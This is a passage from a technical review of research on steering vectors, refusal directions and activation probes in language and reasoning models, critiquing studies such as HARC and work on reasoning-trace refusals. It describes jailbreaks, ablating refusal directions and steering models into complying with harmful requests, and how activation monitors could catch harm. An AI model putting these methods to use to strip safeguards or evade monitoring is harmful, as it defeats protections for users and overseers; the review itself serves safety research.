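Response averaging is the least controlled of the three methods. Altruistic answers may be longer, warmer or more emphatic than selfish ones, and any such differences enter the vector. Filtering ensures that the answers express the trait, but it also favours answers whose style the scoring model rates highly.

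Sun and Zhang found that steering towards forgiveness raised the forgiveness scores of the model's answers in every game, but in several games its choices became less forgiving. In a game about trusting someone who had betrayed the player, the steered model talked about rebuilding confidence while sending smaller sums. A refusal vector made the same way could produce cautious language without reliably making the model refuse.

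Writing the contrasting text by hand or matching it closely can limit such confounds. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each of five personality traits, matched for length, topic and grammar, and takes activations at the last token of each sentence. These pairs are more closely matched, but the sentences are no longer the model's own answers.

### Comparing places to read

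*Persona Matters* and Zhong and Li's study each had vectors from both prompt and response tokens but used only one kind, so neither shows which tokens give the better vector.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares vectors for personal values computed from all response tokens with vectors computed from only the first, middle or last five. The all-token vectors raised value scores the most in every model. The five-token vectors had much weaker effects, and some for Llama 3.1 lowered the score they were meant to raise.

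The researchers concluded that information about values is spread across the whole response. That is plausible, but an average over five tokens is also noisier than one over a hundred, and the first five tokens are often a stock opening. A vector from five tokens picked at random from the whole response would help separate these explanations. If it steered as badly as the others, noise would be the more likely cause.

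The response direction for a trait also depends on the kind of text it is taken from. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares vectors for the same traits taken from descriptions, dialogue and narration. The cosine similarity between vectors from different kinds of text was below 0.5. In Apertus-8B, the vector from descriptions had an average steering effect of 25.9 when the model wrote descriptions and 14.5 when it wrote dialogue. The vector from dialogue had a larger effect than the description vector on dialogue, at 18.6, but a smaller one on descriptions, at 12.7. The effects varied a lot between prompts, with standard deviations of about 25 to 32, which makes the ranking less certain.

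A clearer separation between examples may not give a better steering vector. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits such as optimism to impersonating Marie Curie. They found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well the vector worked. They define this separation as a difference in activations in one passage and as a difference in trait scores in another, so it is unclear which measure the correlation used. Even so, a trait that stands out more during generation may not be easier to steer with a vector taken from response tokens.

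### Trait vectors and refusal

Steering a character trait can unintentionally change refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) computed trait vectors for six models from three families, using answer letters as Panickssery and colleagues had. They tested the steered models on 100 harmful requests. Without steering, Qwen 14B gave unsafe answers to 4% of them. Steering towards self-awareness raised this to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%.

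They then computed a refusal direction from prompt tokens and measured its cosine similarity with each trait vector. Vectors pointing partly towards refusal made the models safer, and those pointing partly against it made them less safe. Under one simple jailbreak, this similarity explained between 85% and 91% of the variation in the safety effect in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen 3B. Judging by the reported p-values, each regression covers only about ten vectors. However, removing the vectors' overlap with refusal also reduced their safety effect, which is good evidence that the overlap causes some of that effect. The results also link prompt and response activations, since a direction taken from the prompt predicted the effects of vectors taken from the response.

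Zhong and Li found a large effect from a vector that overlapped less with the refusal direction. Their vector for a compliant character, read at the end of the prompt, had a cosine of only −0.18 with that direction in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it at layer 20 cut refusals on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, but 56.2% of the steered replies were incoherent or otherwise broken. The remaining 42.2% got past refusal.

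They argue that the overlap is too small for direct cancellation, and that the compliant character instead blocks refusal in the late layers. Their main evidence comes from removing the character direction at different layers.

| Layer where the direction was removed | Refusals |
|---|---|
| 18 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% |
| 22 | 85.9% |
| 24 | 49.8% |

The results for layers 18 and 20 follow almost entirely from the experiment's design. Removal at layer 18 happens before the vector is added, so it can't undo the steering, while removal at layer 20 takes the vector out as soon as it is added. The other two rows are more informative because they show that the added vector had much of its effect between layers 22 and 24, though they don't show where a model's character would normally affect its refusals. The results from Li and colleagues suggest that a small negative cosine can also matter when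 the added vector is large.

### Harm that reappears in the reply

The most detailed comparison of prompt and response directions for safety is *HARC*, in which Chua and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They already had a harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and a refusal direction from the last template token. To find response versions of both, they averaged activations over the first 32 response tokens for three kinds of reply:

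- benign replies to harmless requests
- refusals of harmful requests
- harmful replies, which they obtained by removing the prompt-derived refusal direction so that the model complied.

If $\bar h$ is the average for each group, the two response directions, each scaled to length one, are

$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}.$$

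This gave four directions, one each for harmfulness and refusal in the prompt and in the response. Chua and colleagues report that at layer 12 of Llama, all four were entangled along one shared axis. At layer 27, the two harmfulness directions were similar to each other, as were the two refusal directions, while harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular.

They then measured harmfulness in the replies to the three kinds of successful jailbreak, which used role-play, rewording and computer code. Rewording and code had suppressed harmfulness at the end of the request, but it reappeared in the replies. Replies to the role-play and reworded requests had about as much as ordinary harmful replies. Replies to the code requests had less, but still more than benign ones.

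Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even when it had not recognised the request as harmful. This result is important for monitoring because a monitor would have a second chance to catch a harmful exchange during the response.

Another explanation for the missing signal in the prompt is that the prompt direction came from plain harmful requests in AdvBench. Prompt probes trained on such data often miss harmful requests with unfamiliar phrasing, so the model may have represented the harm in a reworded request in a way that this direction did not capture. The replies are more familiar, because an answer to a disguised request can look much like an answer to an open one. Reading the response would still have an advantage here, but the reason would be that attackers can disguise a question more easily than its answer. Chua and colleagues suggest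 including such attacks in the data used to find the directions.

The evidence also varies more across models than the main account implies. For Qwen, the paper describes the harmfulness of reworded requests at the end of the prompt as moderate to high in one place and negative in another. The results for code requests are more consistent, with little harmfulness in the prompt and a moderate amount in the reply for both models.

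### The doubtful refusal signal

Chua and colleagues also found that the response-side refusal signal rose in replies where the model went on to comply. They interpret this as refusal arising too late to change the reply. A simpler explanation is that the rise results from how they built the directions.

Both formulas use the same average, $\bar h_{\text{harmful}}$, with a plus sign in one and a minus sign in the other. The score of the average harmful reply on the refusal direction, relative to the average benign reply, is therefore

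$$(\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}}) \cdot v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} = \lVert \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}} \rVert \cos\bigl(v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}}, v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}}\bigr).$$

When the cosine between the two response directions is positive, harmful replies must score higher on "refusal" than benign ones. At layer 27 the cosine was 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, so harmful replies that lie one unit from benign replies would score higher on the refusal direction by those amounts, even if the model made no late attempt to refuse. The jailbreak replies clustered with the harmful ones, so the positive cosine could explain their refusal scores too.

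Comparing complying replies with refusals of the same jailbreak prompts would be more informative. The plotted groups were benign requests, ordinary harmful requests and the three jailbreaks, with no separate group of refusals. By construction, refusals score higher on the refusal direction than the harmful replies used to compute it. It would be useful to know where the jailbreak replies fall between the two.

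The shared average also makes the angles hard to interpret. If the three groups of replies were equally far apart, their averages would form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine between the two directions would be −0.5. Zero is therefore not a neutral value, and a right angle isn't good evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate. Computing each direction from its own half of the harmful replies would prevent shared noise from affecting the cosine, but equally spaced groups would still give −0.5. Computing the refusal direction from a separate contrast, such as harmless requests that were refused and harmless requests that were answered, would avoid this problem.

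The cosines don't fit the simple picture very well either. At layer 12 of Llama, the response directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine of 0.45 (about 63 degrees), although Llama is supposed to have one shared axis. In Qwen, the cosine between these two directions rose from 0.42 at layer 12 to 0.69 at layer 27. The cosine between Qwen's prompt and response directions at layer 27 was only 0.31 for harmfulness and 0.30 for refusal.

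Chua and colleagues report that the pattern largely held in three more model families. But they examined each model at the layer that scored highest for this pattern. The score multiplies how separate the two concepts are by how similar each concept is across positions. Some layer in each model would score fairly well even if the pattern were weak overall.

Finally, they plotted each group of replies at the token where that group's signal peaked, because different attacks show harm and refusal at different points. A peak is higher than a typical value, and plotting only the peak doesn't show when the signal appeared. That timing matters because a harmfulness signal that rises before the reply contains any dangerous detail may reflect what the model is about to write, while one that rises only at the name of a dangerous substance may be a response to the name.

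### Training with prompt and response directions

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is also a training method based on the four directions. On harmful requests, training pushes the activations towards both harmfulness and refusal. For the prompt, the penalty is

$$L = \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the cosine between the activation at the last template token and the refusal direction. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the harmfulness term is zero and the penalty is 0.3. On harmless requests, any positive cosine counts as a penalty. The response version does the same with the average over the first 32 tokens. Two further terms train the model to write refusals of harmful requests and keep its predictions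 on harmless ones close to the original.

The full method reduced the average harmfulness score across four attacks from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen. The score is a judge's rating, from 0 for a safe reply to 1 for full compliance. Both models also refused fewer of the harmless questions in XSTest.

To find out which position mattered, Chua and colleagues trained versions with only the prompt penalty, only the response penalty, or both. They tested each version against three attacks, based on rewording, persuasion and code.

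| Training | Llama: all attacks | Llama: code attack | Llama: harmless refused | Qwen: all attacks | Qwen: code attack | Qwen: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.350 | 0.109 | 0.631 | 0.417 | 0.091 |
| No direction penalty | 0.233 | 0.390 | 0.065 | 0.400 | 0.490 | 0.096 |
| Prompt only | 0.120 | 0.270 | 0.039 | 0.147 | 0.270 | 0.057 |
| Response only | 0.113 | 0.220 | 0.078 | 0.217 | 0.330 | 0.104 |
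| Both | 0.120 | 0.290 | 0.035 | 0.173 | 0.340 | 0.026 |

Either penalty made both models much more resistant to attack than training without one. In Llama, using both penalties worked about as well as using either alone, and in Qwen the prompt penalty alone worked best.

The code attack is the clearest test of the argument for response directions, because it hides harm from the prompt direction but leaves some of it visible in the reply. Response-only training did best against it in Llama, as expected, but prompt-only training did best in Qwen. Training on both positions was the worst of the three options in both models. These results don't support Chua and colleagues' conclusion that protection against such attacks comes from combining the two penalties.

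The joint method's advantage is that it refuses fewer harmless questions, though how many fewer depends on the model. XSTest's safe set has 250 questions, so the gap between 0.035 and 0.039 in Llama is one question. In Qwen, joint training led to about eight fewer wrong refusals than prompt-only training.

### A trigger from the prompt, a vector from the response

Reading activations from both positions can also be useful without retraining the model. A steering vector that always pushes towards refusal makes a model refuse harmless requests, so some methods apply it conditionally. *Representation Engineering* includes a simple version, $h' = h + \operatorname{sign}(h \cdot v)\,v$, which strengthens each activation's existing component along $v$, whether positive or negative.

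Lee and colleagues introduced conditional activation steering (CAST), which compares a prompt's activations with a condition vector and adds a behaviour vector only if they match. Checking the prompt allows the method to act before any harm is done, and deriving the behaviour vector from contrasting endings to the same question isolates refusal well.

Chua and colleagues compared HARC with CAST. They computed CAST's refusal vector from 100 ordinary questions, each with a compliant and a non-compliant ending, using activations only from the endings. In Llama, steering with this vector lowered the average harmfulness score across four attacks only from 0.430 to 0.355. It also raised wrong refusals on XSTest from 0.109 to 0.283 and lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 74.4% to 58.0%. In Qwen, the harmfulness score fell only from 0.632 to 0.589.

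These figures come from the default settings of CAST's demonstration, so they are weak evidence against conditional steering in general. Chua and colleagues specify the behaviour vector, layers and strength but no condition. The vector may therefore have been active on many harmless prompts, which would explain the rise in wrong refusals. Even a well-tuned condition would tend to miss harmful requests that look harmless until the model answers them.

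### Wording, topic and borrowed text

HARC's response directions also show the three main confounds of reading at response tokens.

The wording of refusals is the hardest to avoid. Chua and colleagues' example refusal is one short sentence saying that the model can't help. A refusal this short fits entirely within the 32-token average, so the average contains little except the stock phrase. The harmful example opens with "Sure, here is how", so the difference between the two groups must include the difference between these openings.

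Topic affects the harmfulness direction more, because the harmful replies discuss weapons or fraud while the benign example recommends books on Roman history. A direction computed from these groups may respond to dangerous subjects in general. A good control would be harmless replies on the same subjects, such as a history of bomb disposal or advice on spotting fraud.

The third problem is text that the model would not normally have written. HARC's harmful replies came from a model with its refusal direction removed. If the activations also came from that altered model, they would have no component along the removed direction. Subtracting them from the refusal activations would then add some of the prompt direction to the response direction, and part of the similarity between the two would be an artefact. Running the unaltered model on the replies avoids this, but the activations then come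 from text that it would probably have refused to write.

Ardoin and colleagues had a model read text that had been generated with a steering vector. The model's activations grew more similar to that vector as the text went on, while their similarity to vectors that hadn't been used stayed around zero or below. Averaging activations over many response tokens could therefore pick up a trait that the model reading the text doesn't have.

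### Reading in one place and steering in another

The place where researchers read a vector is often not where they apply it.

| Study | Where the vector comes from | Where it is added |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | one template token | every token |
| Panickssery and colleagues | a supplied answer letter | every token after the prompt |
| Zhong and Li | the last prompt token | every token |
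| *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* | the response average | every forward pass |
| *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* | the final answer, without the reasoning | every generated token, including the reasoning |

If a response vector added during generation works better than a prompt vector added to the prompt, the improvement could come from either the vector or where it was added. Researchers would need to try both vectors in both places to separate the two effects.

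They would also need to adjust the strength for each place, because adding the same vector to more tokens has a larger total effect. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists the maximum strengths used in one set of experiments with difference-in-means vectors.

| Tokens steered | Maximum strength, Gemma | Maximum strength, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
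| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All response tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

A comparison at a single strength, such as 5, could make steering at the last prompt token look ineffective when the strength was just too low.

Adding the same vector at every token also only roughly imitates how an instruction works. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures how much an instruction to show a trait changes the activations at each token. The change varied greatly between tokens, and in some layers the instruction had almost no direct effect except on the first few tokens of the question.

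Steering only the prompt can change the reply. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes vectors trained to work at a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt. Their effect lasts through generation because later tokens attend to the altered prompt tokens. This approach adds about one thirty-seventh as much computation as the method it was compared with, and it disturbs the model's attention less.

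Zhu and Zhu (2026) got similar results with ordinary difference-in-means vectors in *One Token Can Be Enough*. They steered four models on five tasks, including refusing harmful requests, and intervened for only one or five tokens, starting at the last prompt token. This often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the models' performance on other tasks. Steering throughout the reply gave stronger control in some cases.

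They also worked out roughly how strong a single intervention has to be to replace several. If a method adds a vector with strength $\lambda$ at a set of tokens $S$, the matching strength at a single token $j$ is

$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j},$$

where $a_i$ is the attention that a later token pays to token $i$. Suppose a method steers five tokens with strength 1. If the last prompt token has an attention weight of 0.10 and the other four have 0.05 each, steering the last prompt token alone needs a strength of 0.30 / 0.10 = 3. The formula matches the output of one attention head approximately and doesn't guarantee the same behaviour over a whole reply. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, this strength did give the closest match of those tried.

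In one example, Zhu and Zhu steered only the last prompt token, and the model wrote "Sorry" and continued refusing without further steering. This fits the finding that safety training acts mostly on the first few words of a reply. The example doesn't show what kept the refusal going, because later tokens could attend to both the steered prompt token and the word "Sorry". Removing the steering from the stored activations after the first word, but keeping "Sorry" in the reply, would show whether that word alone was enough to sustain the refusal.

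## Reasoning models, where refusal can form after the prompt

An ordinary chat model computes the first word of its answer at the last template token of the prompt, so much of what makes it refuse must be present by then. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace first. At the end of the prompt, it computes only the first word of that trace, which is often "Okay" whether or not a refusal follows. It computes the first word of its answer at the template tokens that close the trace, which may come thousands of tokens later. Refusal could form at either point or anywhere in between.

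Activations near the end of the prompt still predict the outcome fairly well for most prompts. For some, though, the outcome depends on which reasoning trace the model happens to write, so prompt-time activations can't show which outcome will occur.

### Several traces from one prompt

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) measured how much the reasoning trace affects refusal in four open models. Three of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, are distilled models, which learned to reason by imitating text from a larger model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, learned partly through reinforcement learning and was trained to reason about written safety rules in its trace.

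The researchers collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks. For this test they added 500 more borderline prompts, because GPT-OSS refused so many of the originals. Each model wrote five traces per prompt and five answers per trace, for up to 25 answers per prompt. GPT-OSS-20B also served as the judge, scoring every answer, including its own, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific and convincing help, without seeing the trace.

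If the outcome depends on the trace and not only on the prompt, answers that follow the same trace should agree more than answers that follow different traces. Suppose a prompt has two traces, and every answer after the first scores 0 while every answer after the second scores 1. The standard deviation is then 0.5 across all the answers but zero within each trace. The table gives both standard deviations, averaged over all prompts.

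| Model | Standard deviation across all answers to a prompt | Standard deviation across answers to the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace reduced the spread in every model, but these averages can exaggerate the effect. Suppose 24 of 25 answers are refusals and one, by chance, is not. The standard deviation across all 25 is 0.20. Within the trace that has the odd answer it is 0.40, and within the other four it is zero, so the average within traces is 0.08. The spread has fallen by more than half even though the trace had no influence. The reductions in the first three models are small enough for this to explain a good part of them, but the fifteenfold reduction in GPT-OSS is too large for that.

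Individual prompts give better evidence. In each model, Yamaguchi and colleagues found prompts for which some traces led to refusal every time and others led to compliance every time. Suppose a prompt has five traces with five answers each, and half the answers are refusals. If the trace had no effect, the chance that all five answers would agree within every trace would be about one in a million. The prompt is the same for all the answers, so the difference must come from the text of the trace.

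Such prompts are a minority in at least two of the models. The researchers selected prompts with a standard deviation of at least 0.43 overall and at most 0.03 within traces. In GPT-OSS, the overall standard deviation averaged only 0.045 across all prompts, so at most about 10% of them can have met the first condition. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 24% for Qwen3-8B and 49% for the distilled Llama model, though the true shares may be much lower.

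### Settled by the opening sentence, or gradually

A trace can determine the outcome even if the model never really weighs the request in it, because a random choice of words near the beginning could be enough. To find out when the outcome becomes fixed, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 of the selected prompts for each of two models. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model write the rest of the trace and an answer ten times from each cut.

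In the distilled Llama model, the outcomes stopped varying early in the trace, often after one sentence. In GPT-OSS they settled more gradually. The individual traces that the researchers plotted also changed gradually, which matters because an average over 32 prompts could look gradual even if each trace had a sudden turning point in a different place. However, the researchers plotted only three prompts per model.

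The researchers then gave the distilled model an opening sentence and let it continue 15 times. Openings with almost the same meaning had opposite results. For one harmful request, the average score was 0.00 when the opening described someone asking the question and 0.98 when it had the model itself trying to work out the answer. The same two sentences gave 0.13 and 1.00 in the distilled Qwen model, which had the same teacher.

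The paper lists 28 openings for six prompts from the group whose outcomes varied most. Even so, all 11 openings that mention a user or someone asking led to scores of 0.11 or lower, so such mentions were very reliably associated with refusal. The other 17 led to scores from 0.00 to 0.99.

This resembles the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues found in ordinary models, where a few words of apology produce a refusal. Here the decisive words come at the start of the trace and contain no apology. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a distilled model may copy the form of its teacher's reasoning without its full function. That fits the pattern the two DeepSeek models share. But GPT-OSS is also larger and had explicit safety training, so the comparison can't show that distillation is the cause.

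### How much the prompt already predicts

The best evidence for an early decision is in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* by Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026). They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 harmless ones that models often refuse by mistake. They used a vote of four safety classifiers to label whether each final answer was a refusal.

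A linear probe on the first token of the trace predicted that outcome with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95 when the researchers scored harmful and harmless prompts separately. The first token is a response-time position, but its text was almost useless to a classifier, so the information in the activation must have come mainly from the prompt.

This control rules out the first word of the trace as the explanation, but not the wording of the prompt, because the researchers trained and tested the probes on the same collections.

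Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 points along the prompt. Accuracy was low at most of these points, where tokens can't yet reflect the full request, and rose sharply at the end. The researchers left out the fixed template text, so the rise seems to occur by the end of the user's message, where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness more clearly than refusal.

They next cut traces at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length and sampled eight answers from each cut. With $q$ as the share of refusals, they measured disagreement as $4q(1-q)$, which is 0 when all answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Average disagreement was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the trace. They conclude that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome.

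An average of 0.2 could mean that about 5% of answers differ from the majority at every cut, or that answers are almost evenly split at about a fifth of the cuts and settled at the rest. The model also appears to have answered directly from the shortened trace. If so, agreement among those answers doesn't show that they match the answer the model would have given after finishing its reasoning. Because the first cut comes after 20% of the trace, the result is also compatible with the opening sentence determining the outcome.

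That makes the conflict with Yamaguchi and colleagues smaller than it looks. Ri and colleagues averaged over whole collections, in which the prompt usually leaves little doubt about whether the model will refuse, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues selected the prompts where the reasoning trace determined whether the model refused.

The trace does change some outcomes in Ri and colleagues' own data. They compared each model's usual answer with and without reasoning, using 32 samples of each. The usual answer switched between refusal and compliance on 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt set. Reasoning made three of the models more likely to answer, on both harmful and harmless prompts, and made GPT-OSS less likely to. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models become less safe only when the trace is switched on.

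Text that looks like deliberation often has no detectable effect on the answer. Between 15% and 34% of traces changed stance at least once, for example from planning to refuse to planning to help. Most of these changes (71% to 92%) had no statistically significant effect, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of sampled answers already agreed. Changes that did affect the answer nearly always moved it in the direction the text suggested.

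In other models, the signal builds up during the trace. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, studied previously safe models after further training on maths and science reasoning had weakened their refusals. They used only harmful prompts, so a probe couldn't succeed by separating harmful requests from harmless ones. For the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model, the probe's F1 score for predicting a safe answer rose from about 50 before the trace to between 75 and 80 at the end.

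The researchers trained their probe on complete traces, which could make it less accurate at early positions. But probes trained specifically for early positions did no better, so a poor fit probably isn't the main reason for the rise. The difference from Ri and colleagues' results more likely comes from the choice of models. When further training has weakened a model's refusals, the prompt may do less to determine whether the model refuses.

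Chan and colleagues' probe also did better than classifiers that read the text of the trace. With 500-token traces from the s1.1 model, the probe scored 69 and the best text classifier scored 52. The advantage was less clear in two DeepSeek models, where a text classifier ranked the answers at least as well as the probe. Activations in the trace can therefore add information beyond the text, but how much they add varies between models.

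Early signals also appear for choices unrelated to refusal. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe predicted whether a model would call an external tool, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction reversed between 7% and 79% of these choices, depending on the model and the test, and the new reasoning often contained justifications for the reversed choice rather than objections to it.

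### Directions from the trace and from the end of the prompt

Yamaguchi and colleagues also made one of the few direct comparisons between prompt-time and response-time refusal directions. They computed one difference-in-means direction from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the average over all tokens of the trace. They removed each direction at every token and measured how much the model complied with requests it normally refused. Since they intervened at the same tokens both times, any difference in compliance should come from the directions themselves.

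The main test used 24 prompts that all four models refused. The researchers also counted the refusals that remained on the full test set of 487 prompts, treating an average score below 0.4 as a refusal.

| Model | Compliance score, trace direction | Compliance score, prompt direction | Refusals before removal | Refusals, trace direction | Refusals, prompt direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.888 | 0.294 | 38.7% | 0.4% | 10.1% |
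| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.713 | 0.819 | 29.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.498 | 0.604 | 60.0% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.519 | 0.562 | 93.4% | 3.5% | 7.0% |

On the 24 prompts, the trace direction was far more effective in the distilled Llama model, and the prompt direction was slightly more effective in the other three. The scores had standard deviations between 0.28 and 0.49. If answers to the same prompt tend to agree, there are effectively only 24 observations, and the standard error of each difference is roughly 0.10 to 0.14. The gap of 0.59 in the Llama model is much larger than that, but the other three gaps, of 0.04 to 0.11, are small enough that they could be due to chance.

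On the 487 prompts, the trace direction left fewer refusals in all four models, though by only 0.2 and 1.0 percentage points in two of them. The two tests measure different things, because a direction can bring many answers just above 0.4 without producing high scores. The larger test also includes many prompts that the models would have answered anyway.

The GPT-OSS results depend heavily on the scoring. With the prompt direction removed, 39.9% of runs on the 24 prompts never reached an answer, often because the trace looped or turned into gibberish. These runs were scored as 0. The completed runs averaged about 0.94, compared with about 0.54 for the trace direction. The prompt direction was therefore much stronger if a broken trace counts as a failure to refuse, or much more damaging if it counts as a failure of the method.

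The prompt and trace directions differ in more than token position. The prompt direction came from prompts for which at least 80% of all answers had the same outcome, while the trace direction came from individual traces whose five answers all agreed. The researchers chose the best layer for each direction using part of the test set, which may overstate how well both directions work. In every model, the trace direction came from a later layer than the prompt direction.

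Their data could be used to compute a better-controlled trace direction by comparing only refusing and complying traces for the same prompt, so that the topic and harmfulness of the request cancel out.

Neither direction isolated refusal as cleanly as in ordinary chat models. Removing the trace direction typically lowered scores on hard reasoning tests by 5% to 30% in relative terms, whereas Arditi and colleagues found little such damage. The prompt and trace directions also had low cosine similarity in most layers, so a model's refusals seem to depend on more than one direction.

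### Steering with the trace fixed or rewritten

The choice of position mattered most in the distilled Llama model. *Beyond a Single Direction* examined the same model with a different experiment, which separates the effect of the activations from the effect of the written trace. The researchers took 100 harmful requests that the model refused and steered it away from refusal, using a direction from the end of the prompt. In some runs they kept the original trace, which had led to a refusal, and in others they let the model write a new trace under steering. They also gave the new traces to the unsteered model. The table shows how many refusals turned into compliance.

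| | Original trace | Trace written under steering |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without steering | 0% | 48% |
| Answer with steering | 39% | 94% |

Changing only the activations or only the trace reversed fewer than half of the refusals, while changing both reversed nearly all of them. If the two changes worked independently on each request, together they would reverse 1 − 0.61 × 0.52, or about 68%. The observed rate is higher, which suggests that the changes reinforce each other or that each works on requests where the other fails.

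With the original trace in place, a direction from the end of the trace reversed 43% of refusals, only slightly more than the direction from the end of the prompt. If refusal simply moved from the end of the prompt to the end of the trace, the later direction should have had a clearer advantage.

When the researchers removed the trace, steering reversed 70% of refusals. They conclude that the original trace counteracts steering. But their baseline included a trace. Without one, the model might have answered some of these requests even if it hadn't been steered.

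The steering direction came from the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, so it may represent harmfulness as well as refusal. Steering might have made the model treat a request as harmless and write its new trace accordingly. The researchers noticed that the original traces stressed ethical objections and the steered ones left them out, but they didn't check this across all samples. The figures also come from the best-performing layers in a single model.

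Even so, the swapped traces are good evidence that refusal depends partly on the trace's text. When given traces it would not normally have written, the unsteered model complied with 48 requests that it had otherwise refused. A monitor or steering method that works only on prompt activations would miss this part of refusal.

### The refusal cliff

The traces in that experiment supported refusal. But in models with weaker safety training, a trace often ends in compliance even when the model seems to recognise the harm. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) argues that these models hold an intention to refuse through most of the trace and lose it just before the answer.

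The researchers trained a linear probe to give each token a refusal score between 0 and 1. In poorly aligned models, the score rose during a harmful request, stayed high through the reasoning trace and then dropped sharply at the template tokens that close it. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Better-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. Cutting the trace short made the cliff smaller and refusals more common.

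The cliff depends heavily on how the researchers built the probe. They trained it only on examples from one position, the last closing template token. The refusals were answers to harmful AdvBench requests, and the other examples were ordinary answers to harmless UltraChat requests. The researchers then applied the probe to every token of the prompt and the trace.

Such a probe could have learned to detect refusal, harmful topics or the style of AdvBench. It may predict the answer well at the position where it was trained, so a low score there before a harmful answer is correct. Scores in the middle of a trace can't be checked against the answer in the same way. A trace about a dangerous subject could score high because of its topic, even when the model is not about to refuse. If the score then fell before the answer, the model would seem to have lost an intention to refuse, but the change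 would be in what the probe was responding to.

The refusal labels are another problem. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if a phrase such as "I'm sorry" appeared in its first 32 tokens. *Beyond a Single Direction* compared phrase matching with human labels for 50 answers from the distilled Llama model, and phrase matching caught only 36% of the refusals. A probe trained on such labels may therefore partly detect an upcoming apology. If so, a drop in its score at the end of the trace may partly reflect the lack of an apology, which is already visible in the answer.

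Ri and colleagues measured something different along the trace, the separation between runs that ended in refusal and runs that ended in compliance. At each point they computed

$$J = \frac{\lVert \mu_R - \mu_C \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W},$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_C$ are the average activations of the two groups and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W$ is the total variance within them. In all four models, $J$ was high at the first token of the trace, low through the middle and high again at the end.

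This fits the sceptical reading of the cliff. If the middle of a trace mainly reflects that the subject is dangerous, a harmfulness signal will be high whether the model refuses or answers. That would produce both the high plateau Yin and colleagues found and the weak separation Ri and colleagues found.

However, the low $J$ in the middle of the trace may be partly an effect of wording. Traces tend to open with the same word, while their middles contain many different words, which increases the variance within each group. If the squared distance between the group averages stays at 4 while the variance rises from 4 to 16, $J$ falls from 1 to 0.25. Training a separate probe at each point in the trace, and testing it on traces from other collections, would show whether the information really fades.

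Yin and colleagues' interventions provide stronger evidence. They looked for attention heads whose output lowered the refusal score at the closing tokens and found a small group, mostly in the later layers, which they call refusal suppression heads. Switching these heads off was bound to raise the score, because they had been chosen using the same probe that produces it. But switching off 3% of heads also cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10%, which the selection method did not guarantee.

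These heads therefore contribute to harmful compliance at the end of the trace. It is less certain that they suppress an existing intention to refuse, because disabling them might make a model refuse more in general. An important check would be to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests when the heads are disabled. The researchers also warn that switching off many heads can make the output collapse.

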